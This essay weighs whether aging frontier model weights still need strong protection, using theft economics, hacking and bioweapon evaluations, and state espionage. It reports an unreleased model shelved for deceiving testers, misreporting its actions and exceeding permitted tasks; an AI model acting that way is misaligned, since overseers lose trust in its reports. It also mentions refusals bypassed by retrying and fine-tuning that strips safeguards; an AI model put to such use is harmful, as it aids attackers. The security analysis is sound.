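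These results fit the worked example surprisingly well. If a crack takes 20% of the revenue a game has yet to earn, and that revenue halves every three weeks, the loss should be 5% after six weeks and just over 1% after 12. A match with three rounded figures is weak evidence for the exact formula, but it is consistent with the owner losing a fairly steady share of a shrinking amount.

The games also provide a rough comparison for θ. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that games lost, on average, about 19% of their revenue in each week a crack was available. With θ at 0.19, the AI developer's best spending would be $18.7 million for the longer half-life and $11.9 million for the shorter one.

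The estimates are somewhat uncertain. Volckmann lacked the publishers' sales records and used Steam reviews and player counts instead, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. Press accounts of the results also differ slightly. heise online's *Games* gives an average loss of 15% and a median of 20% over the first 12 weeks. It also reports that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked quickly, which makes it less likely that the losses simply reflect the kind of game thieves chose.

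Game publishers still protect games that have a short sales life, but they concentrate that protection at the start. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* describes a strong incentive to protect the first few weeks and little reason to keep paying after three months. Denuvo can also cause technical problems, and many players dislike it, so removing it later may win some sales. A publisher with a major release every three months would need protection all year, as would an AI developer with frequent releases.

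An AI developer cannot copy the publishers' timetable exactly, partly because its older models may keep bringing in revenue for longer, as Anthropic's have. Ending protection for an old model may also expose a newer one that shares its base model or sits on the same network, whereas a publisher can usually remove Denuvo from one game without weakening another's protection.

Cracks and weight theft also hurt the owner differently. Every buyer of a game receives the files, and a crack can quickly become a free substitute for the product. Stolen weights are harder to use, and the thief may never share them. The 19% figure from games is therefore probably too high for a secret theft by a state, but it may be too low for a public leak if the model's business customers can easily switch to another host.

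The largest difference between games and AI models is the potential harm to people other than the owner. A publisher who drops Denuvo's copy protection from a game after 12 weeks risks losing a few sales. A developer who stops guarding a model at the same age may also lose few sales, but someone could still steal the model and use it to attack a hospital's computers.

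## Whether a stolen model stays dangerous after it is outdated

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights have limited value because newer models soon surpass them. Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of weight security, said their value depends on what the attacker wants. A newer model matters if countries are competing for economic progress, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He worried more about someone using a model to do something terrible. If tests showed that a model could help with that, he would not "really care that the company a few months later is even more capable".

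A model that can help someone black out a city can still do so after its successor comes out, and the power company is no safer unless it has improved its defences in the meantime. But Nevo's answer assumes that the model can help with something terrible, which in 2024 was mostly a worry about future models. It also leaves out the possibility that a free model might do the same job, in which case preventing the theft would not prevent the attack.

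### Three measures of danger

Whether an old stolen model counts as dangerous depends on what one measures:

- Total danger is the harm someone could do with the stolen model.
- Marginal risk is the part of that harm that nobody could do with the tools already available.
- Danger net of defences is the harm that remains possible after potential victims have protected themselves.

As an illustration, suppose a new closed model with its safeguards removed can break into 1,000 company networks, and the best open-weight model can break into 400 of them. Four months later, a new open-weight model can break into every network the closed model can. Meanwhile, the companies repair a tenth of the remaining weak networks each month, so the share still weak after t months is 0.9^t.

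| Months after release | Total danger | Marginal risk | Danger net of defences | Harm that guarding the weights can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 600 | 810 | 486 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 656 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0 | 430 | 0 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 0 | 282 | 0 |

The last column is the marginal risk multiplied by the share of networks that are still weak. This calculation assumes that companies repair all kinds of weak networks at the same rate.

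Nevo was talking about total danger, which does not fall. The argument from ageing is about marginal risk, meaning the risk that the theft adds, and that disappears after four months. The 656 networks still vulnerable at that point are in more danger than before, because anyone can download a model that can break into them. For the same reason, better protection for the original weights would not make any of them safer.

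With real models, marginal risk would probably fall more gradually than in the table, because open-weight models improve in several steps. Total danger can also rise if a thief learns to get more out of the same weights.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Developers and government institutes use capability thresholds, levels of ability fixed in advance, to judge whether a model could do severe harm. A model that crosses a threshold stays above it when a better model appears. The UK AI Security Institute's test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, is also fixed, though it is not a formal threshold.

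Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these exercises before April 2025.

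UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

These tests show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, but they used an easy target. The simulated company has about 20 machines, and the intruder starts with a way in. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

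The results also suggest that a stolen copy could become more dangerous with age. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a thief might get further by running the same weights for longer.

On this test, however, closed models did not keep their monopoly for long. Kimi K3, which succeeded in one attempt in ten, was due for release as an open-weight model 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try ten times and needs only one success.

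### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's tests used much harder targets. The company rates a model as Critical for hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

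In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It responded with measures that included stronger protection and encryption for model weights. OpenAI based that decision on what Astra might be able to do, not on how long Astra would stay ahead of its rivals.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known flaws in Chrome's V8 software on which Kimi K3 scored 32%. OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had got into Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

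In expert-led assessments, Astra also attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is stronger evidence of danger than the simulated network, because the flaws were in real, well-protected software. But OpenAI ran the evaluation and has published only a summary. The examples cover a browser and an operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so the rating also depends on OpenAI's judgement. Shutting down a hospital or a power grid would take more than breaking into a machine.

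### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic considered the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusions on both thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

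Anthropic based these judgements on tests with human participants and on automated tests of tasks such as designing RNA sequences. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. So Anthropic judged two stronger models partly with tests it had already used on a weaker one. Good results on such tests may also be weak evidence of whether someone could make a weapon in a real laboratory.

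The way Anthropic sells these models makes theft more serious. The publicly available Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, but it has extra safeguards, including classifiers that detect requests about hacking and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. A paid Fable 5 account, however cheap, is a poor substitute for someone who wants the model's dangerous abilities.

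The number of models above a threshold also grows over time, because new models cross it and old ones keep the abilities that put them there. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as another model the company treats as CB-1, even though it is not Anthropic's most capable.

A randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that models help novices this much. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported on 153 novices who did laboratory biology with or without help from AI models, and found no significant difference between the groups on the main outcome. Such a trial directly tests marginal risk, because it compares people who have a model with people who don't.

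However, the trial used models from mid-2025, about a year before Mythos 5, and there appears to be no comparable trial with models from 2026. It was also too small to rule out a useful amount of help. With 153 people in two roughly equal groups, a true rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% would miss statistical significance more than half the time. And because the participants were novices, the trial cannot show how much a model would help the well-resourced groups that worried Anthropic in June.

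Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That was a reasonable precaution, but it does not show that the models gave such help. If models from that period were of little use in the laboratory, as the result suggests, guarding their weights today would do little to prevent a biological attack, whatever open-weight models can do.

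### When an equal model is free to download

An old model can do serious harm, so the best defence of the argument from ageing rests on how much of that harm better security would prevent. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing open-weight models by their marginal risk. The same reasoning applies to theft. Once an equally capable model is free to download, stealing the old closed one adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do.

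The free model is unlikely to have better safeguards than the stolen one. Casper and colleagues point out that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, UK AISI got past the refusal by retrying a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop AISI and CAISI from using it for attacks in their tests.

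In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why dangerous abilities will keep spreading. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government can track the few organisations able to afford the best model. But any fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper to reach, so more people will be able to get a model that reaches it.

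Toner compares trying to keep a dangerous level of AI ability out of circulation indefinitely to controlling nuclear weapons in an imaginary world where a weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that controlling AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

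The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls attempts to restrict access to models brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, and recommends spreading defences across society instead. This argument is persuasive for old weights. A million dollars would probably do more good updating hospital computers than protecting a model that attackers can already match.

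### What an attacker can do in four months

The defence is much weaker before the free model arrives. A thief with enough chips could run many attacks like UK AISI's simulated one at once. An attempt that used all 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 at the prices Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a thousand would cost about $85,000.

A stolen frontier model might cost several times as much to run, but this would still be little compared with the cost of training one. A thousand attempts use 100 billion tokens, which by Ord's formula takes about 1% of the computing needed to pre-train a GPT-4-level model. Falling prices do little to reduce the incentive to steal for an attacker who wants to do harm before anyone else has the same ability, because that attacker cannot wait for a cheaper model.

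The harm from a stolen model can also last after open-weight models catch up. A hospital that loses patient records in the second month does not get them back when an open-weight model catches up in the fourth. A stolen model can find unknown software flaws, as Astra did during its evaluation, and the thief can keep them to use after the model is outdated, until someone else finds and fixes them. A group that wants to make a weapon might need a model's help with only one difficult step, and would keep what it had learned.

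### Time to prepare

Potential victims also need time to prepare before a free model catches up. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI, which measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, describes it in much the same way. The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues more generally that such preparation should complement limits on what AI models can do.

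Toner's examples include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks and building the newest models into defensive software. Against biological weapons, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work on many viruses. She offers these as a sketch and notes that she is not an expert in either field.

A theft ends the buffer early for the thief. If nobody notices it, everyone else keeps preparing for an attack they expect months later. In the worked example, a thief who steals the closed model after one month can break into 540 networks that no free model can reach. If the developer had kept the weights safe until the fourth month, companies would have repaired 146 of these networks before anyone could attack them, and the other 394 would have been safe for three more months.

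This benefit depends on how fast the victims adapt. If companies repaired only 1% of weak networks each month, the same three months would save about 18 networks instead of 146. A firm can install a software update within days, but expanding vaccine production takes far longer than four months. Guarding new weights therefore gives defenders useful time against hacking, but a few months may make little difference against a biological attack unless preparations are already well advanced.

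Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances very fast, or if infrastructure operators find it extremely hard to change their security practices, attacks could still do huge damage. She also warns that someone might find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She objects to trying to block the spread of abilities indefinitely, but she supports limited efforts to delay it, and her criticism does not cover policies aimed at frontier models. Someone who accepts her case could therefore stop guarding an old model and still want strong protection for a new one.

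The fast progress that makes models outdated may also help defenders. If they use the newest model to find and fix flaws, a model stolen four months ago might find fewer left to exploit. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best model would handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best model of four months earlier could. Nevo's short answer leaves out the possibility that better models make an outdated one less dangerous.

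Toner thinks defenders can use a newer model to counter a stolen older one to some extent in some cases. They need access to the newer model and must act on what it finds. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all its enterprise customers, but it only suggests repairs. Somebody still has to review and install them, which a small hospital with old computers may not do. The advantage is even smaller in biology, because a better model may design a vaccine quickly but cannot manufacture and distribute it.

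### Models that catch up in general but not in danger

The argument that a stolen model becomes less dangerous as it ages also depends on the free model matching it at the harmful task. General test scores are a poor guide to this, as Kimi K3's results show. The Decoder reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, more than twice Kimi K3's score.

In the worked example, suppose the open-weight model that arrives in month four matches the stolen model on general tests but can break into only 700 of the 1,000 networks. The stolen model still puts 300 more networks at risk than the open-weight one does, or 197 after four months of repairs. Its marginal risk stays above zero until an open-weight model matches it at hacking too.

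Open-weight developers can widen this difference by filtering dangerous material out of their training data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another study found that filtering did not work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It is also unclear whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

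If every open-weight developer filtered biology data well, a stolen closed model could remain unusually dangerous for years after open-weight models had passed it in general ability. This filtering would then strengthen the case for guarding old closed weights. A single capable open-weight model trained without it could undo this, since anyone could download that model instead of stealing one.

The measured gaps may be slightly too large because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best performance out of open-weight models, which a determined attacker might do.

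### Old weights and the newest ones

Ageing weakens the case for guarding an old model when a free one can do the same dangerous things. This is probably true of GPT-5. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as closed models that came out three to six months after GPT-5. The biology trial found no clear benefit to novices from models about as old as GPT-5. Stealing GPT-5 now would probably do little to help someone carry out an attack, although OpenAI might still want to guard it if a newer model is built on the same base model.

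The argument fails for the newest models, because stealing them could give an attacker abilities that no downloadable model has. Only tests of the dangerous abilities themselves can show how long this remains true. A developer that relied on Epoch AI's general lag of four months would have relaxed its protection of Mythos Preview in early August 2026, when Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at attacking browsers.

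## What a state gains from stealing a short-lived model

A state can benefit from a stolen model without selling access to it. An intelligence agency might use a copy to find flaws in foreign software or sort through intercepted documents, and a government laboratory might use one to speed up its own AI research. Cheaper rivals reduce what a company can charge for a model's answers, but they don't make this work less useful. The state gains if the stolen model does the work better than any model it could get legally.

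Paid access is a poor substitute for stolen weights, even though any intelligence agency could afford it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But Fable 5.2 has extra safeguards for hacking and biology, and a foreign agency with a paid account would send its targets and plans to an American company's servers.

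A state can run open-weight models on its own machines, which solves the secrecy problem. These models are its most realistic alternative to theft, and they trail the best closed models by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. That lag limits what a single stolen copy of a released model can add.

Some attackers seem interested in model weights. According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were going after proprietary models and source code. The researchers listed model weights among the high-value targets for espionage, but the list also includes computing quotas, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone tries to steal weights.

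### One theft and continued access

Suppose a developer releases a better flagship every four months, and an open-weight model matches each one six months later. A state breaks into the developer's network a month after model A's release. It can copy A and leave, or stay hidden and copy each successor a month after release.

| Months after A's release | Developer's flagship | State that left with one copy | State that stayed | Best free model is as good as |
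|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | The model two releases before A |
| 5 | B | A | B | The model one release before A |
| 9 | C | A | C | A |
| 13 | D | A | D | B |

The single stolen copy of A is better than every free model for five months. By month 10, a free model is as good as B, and there is no reason to keep the copy of A. The state that stayed in the developer's network always has a model one or two releases ahead of anything it could download. If the developer removes it from the network in month 6, the state is left with B, which will stay ahead of free models for only four more months.

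The effect of faster progress is less obvious. Suppose the frontier rises steadily by g points of ability a month and free models trail it by L months. A stolen copy of the newest model starts gL points ahead of the free models and loses that lead over L months, so its total advantage is gL²/2. A state that keeps stealing the newest model stays gL points ahead, for a total advantage of gLT over T months. The table gives both totals in point-months, where one point-month is a lead of one point for one month.

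| Frontier's pace | Lag of free models | One copy | Two years of access | Access compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 6 months | 18 | 144 | 8 times |
| 2 points a month | 6 months | 36 | 288 | 8 times |
| 2 points a month | 4 months | 16 | 192 | 12 times |
| 2 points a month | 3 months | 9 | 144 | 16 times |

If open-weight models stay six months behind, faster progress makes a single stolen copy more valuable, because a six-month lead is then a larger lead in ability. A single copy loses value only if open-weight models also catch up sooner. If the pace doubles and the lag falls to four months, one copy is worth slightly less than before, while continued access is worth a third more. The argument from ageing assumes both fast progress and a short lag, and under those assumptions a state has less reason to steal one model but more reason to keep its access to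 the developer's network.

Real releases can come less than four months apart. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. Updates like this are probably smaller improvements than a new generation, so a thief loses less by missing one.

Staying in a developer's network to steal each new model is also harder than stealing one and leaving, because every theft means moving a very large file out of the network, which gives the developer another chance to notice. Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only one chance, because the victim would tighten its security afterwards, though he wouldn't be surprised if they got many. Long intrusions do happen. Nevo cites the SolarWinds attack, in which a group thought to work for Russian intelligence had about 14 months of undetected access to its victims. If a developer released a flagship model every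 four months, an attacker could steal three or four in that time.

### Models that nobody can buy

A state might want an unreleased model more than any model on the market. The model brings in no sales, so a thief takes no customers by stealing it, and a developer that considered only lost sales would have almost no reason to guard it.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. So for several weeks, OpenAI probably held the weights of a model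 more capable than any it sold.

A state that stole the model would have taken its faults along with its abilities. An army could hardly trust a model that misreports its own actions. The faults would matter less to a hacking unit that can check whether an attack works, or to a laboratory that tests every result.

Theft of GPT-6.1 Astra could still have cost OpenAI future sales. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company planned to keep the model's base and train it further for later GPT-6 models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after the cancellation. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 on the same base, someone who stole GPT-6.1 in early October would have had much of the next flagship more than a month before any customer did.

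Anthropic also has unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three from 2026, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3 and notes that an early version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

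Model 3 therefore existed for between six weeks and just over three months before customers could use a version of it, and a thief inside the network could have taken it during that time. Suppose that in the four-month timeline, the developer finishes training each model two months before release. A state that copies A as soon as training ends then has eight months, instead of five, before a free model matches it.

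### Using a stolen model for research

The strongest reason Banerjee gives for stealing an unreleased model is that it could speed up the thief's own AI research. He imagines OpenAI using a future GPT-8 internally to make its research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could get the same speedup, which he thinks would make it much easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. Without that speedup, he thinks the model might be less valuable to steal.

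The next table compares his example with estimates of the current speed-up at Anthropic, assuming that the thief gets the full speed-up for six months and would otherwise work at the old pace.

| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Research done in six months | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest estimate for Anthropic | 6.6 months' worth | 0.6 months |
| 1.4 times | Estimate that includes other companies' models | 8.4 months' worth | 2.4 months |
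| 1.9 times | Main estimate for Anthropic | 11.4 months' worth | 5.4 months |
| 2.9 times | Highest estimate for Anthropic | 17.4 months' worth | 11.4 months |
| 5 times | Banerjee's example | 30 months' worth | 24 months |

Even in the last row, the thief doesn't get ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI has the same model, so both research programmes run five times as fast and the gap between them stays the same. Without the theft, the state would have fallen another two years behind. It would need some further advantage to overtake OpenAI, such as more chips or a pause in OpenAI's work. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI did briefly pause training of its most capable systems and only recently resumed. A thief with a good enough model could have kept going in the meantime.

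### How fast research is going now

The estimates for Anthropic come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. Over 11 weeks, its researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

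In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends". METR's estimate also includes models that Anthropic finished later, so the two findings are partly about different models. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept its old pace.

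The disagreement continued in November, when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for accelerating AI research. Zvi objects that nobody could confidently reach that conclusion after METR's report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also reads the report as evidence that Anthropic has already passed the threshold.

METR's central figure may still be too high for the industry as a whole. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. One possible reason is that part of Anthropic's recent rise came from catching up with OpenAI. Zvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index and that the two are now about level.

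AI assistance also accounts for only part of the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI, according to Lorica. If that is right, AI alone produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times rather than 1.9, and a thief would gain about 4.3 months from using the model for six months.

The true gain would be smaller still, because a thief could already use free models for research. If those made research 1.5 times as fast, a stolen model that made it 1.9 times as fast would add only 2.4 months of progress in half a year.

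Employees' estimates are far higher. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and a programmer who finishes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to run.

Current models are therefore well short of Banerjee's example. A state that stole one for research could gain months of progress, but only if it had good researchers and many chips.

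### Chips to run the copy

A thief also needs chips to run the stolen model, and chips are scarce in China. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, wanted 200,000 Huawei chips for training but could get only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years.

A state short of training chips has more reason to steal a finished model, but the shortage also limits what it can do with the copy. Ord's formula for running costs implies that a few million answers take little computing compared with training. An intelligence agency with a short list of targets would therefore need few chips, while running thousands of research agents all day would take far more.

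Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times DeepSeek's total effective compute, a measure that counts efficiency as well as hardware. A state with DeepSeek's resources that stole the same model could run it at no more than about an eighth of that scale, even if it stopped all its other work. It would also need chips for the experiments the model proposed. The gains in the table above are therefore close to an upper limit for most thieves.

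A government has more options than a company, though. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026 for all of China's AI companies. The Chinese state could, in principle, direct 200,000 of them, or about 27% of the year's output, to one project, leaving fewer for other developers. A country without its own chip industry could not do this, and might gain more from selling its copy of the model than from running it.

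### Methods that the weights leave out

A state that wants to build the next model also needs to know how the developer made the last one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares stealing weights with stealing methods. Stolen weights give the thief a model to use at once, while a stolen method, such as a better way to train, can improve every model the thief builds later.

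Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it further. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have gained no working model, but they could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

A copy of the weights does reveal some methods, including the model's architecture. Banerjee adds that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might repeat trade secrets when asked, though a reader of his post doubted that current frontier models have such material in their training data. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already.

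An intruder who reads a company's internal messages for a year could plausibly collect many of its methods. The RAND study describes methods as scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a thief who copies one file and leaves will miss most of them. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the most important methods could also leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

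Anthropic seems to agree that its methods would help rivals. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts by saying that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. He acknowledges that the cuts also protect Anthropic's business.

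Methods also lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon something better replaces them or someone else discovers them. Methods are also useless to a thief who lacks the computing, data and engineers to apply them.

Better methods can partly make up for a lack of chips. Liang had one chip for every 12.5 he wanted. By the standard estimate, methods become three times as efficient each year, so DeepSeek would need methods about 2.3 years ahead of its own to close that gap. Few developers are likely to have a lead that long, so stolen methods would offset only part of the shortage.

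### Months or years of advantage

Nevo's claim that a theft might put an attacker years ahead was more plausible when he made it in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates at the time put open-weight models as much as 22 months behind closed ones, so a thief could have saved almost two years just by using the stolen model unmodified. By 2026 the measured lag was mostly between three and ten months, and a single stolen copy of a released model probably gives a state no more of a lead than that.

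One theft could still give a state the lasting advantage Nevo described if developers stopped releasing open-weight models, or if those models stayed weak for years at the task the state cares about, such as hacking.

A state with continued access to stolen models could also gain years of research, but at present that would take a long time. At METR's central estimate of a 1.9-times speedup, gaining two years would take about 27 months. The state would have to match Anthropic's chips and staff throughout, and to have had no useful free model beforehand. In Banerjee's example, the same gain would take only six months.

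## Which weights developers guard, and for how long

If developers accept the argument from ageing, they should spend less on guarding weights as models age faster and open-weight rivals catch up. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it does this. But saying so would worry customers and encourage attackers, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

Developers accept parts of the argument when they sell their models. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, tells customers to keep paying for frontier models, partly because a given use will cost less within six months to two years. *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks* also quotes him as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk" than closed ones. He drew no conclusion about how well Anthropic should guard its own weights.

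CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that state-sponsored hackers and insiders, among others, might gain access to its models. The insiders include people who take a job under a false identity and employees pressured by outsiders. Companies usually list every risk they can think of in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to lose from theft or spends to prevent it.

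Anthropic also has a reason to guard its weights that does not depend on sales. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic warns that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A company with that concern should also fear a state secretly stealing its weights, even if it would lose no customers.

### How well developers guard weights now

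The most specific public estimate dates from February 2024. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed then that most AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale, so well-resourced criminals could still get in. He expected that someone had already stolen weights, but thought the models of that time were too weak for the theft to be catastrophic.

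Later assessments are no more encouraging, but they are vaguer, and none measures any one developer's security. In April, Yusuf Mahmood testified that the United States was in no position to safeguard model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). In July, former officials told another House committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). They wanted the agencies to put more resources into protecting AI companies.

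In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The senators asked whether each company could prevent Chinese actors from stealing its models, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes a question to Amazon about how many Chinese nationals have privileged access to weights, and how that number has changed. The senators also asked what government help would be useful.

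Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September. He wanted data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, along with details of their defences, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna warned that one theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

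The five companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no public replies appear to have followed. Full answers would show how often attackers try and what defences they face. They would settle whether companies spend less on security because models age only if the companies also explained how they set their budgets.

### Cost, delay and difficulty

Ladish thought commercial incentives might lead a developer to reach SL3, or even SL4 in some cases, but not SL5. He blamed the difficulty of the task, its cost and the competition between companies. He did not mention the short life of models, which is the basis of the argument from ageing.

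He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and stressed that this was not a careful estimate. A third of Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 would be about $5.7 billion, more than eight times its operating loss for the period. That is probably too high, because some SL5 costs, such as research and facility design, do not grow with a company's spending on chips. But even a tenth of it would be far more than $36.5 million, the most a developer could justify spending in any version of the earlier worked example. At that price, a company would turn down SL5 whether its models lasted four months or ten years.

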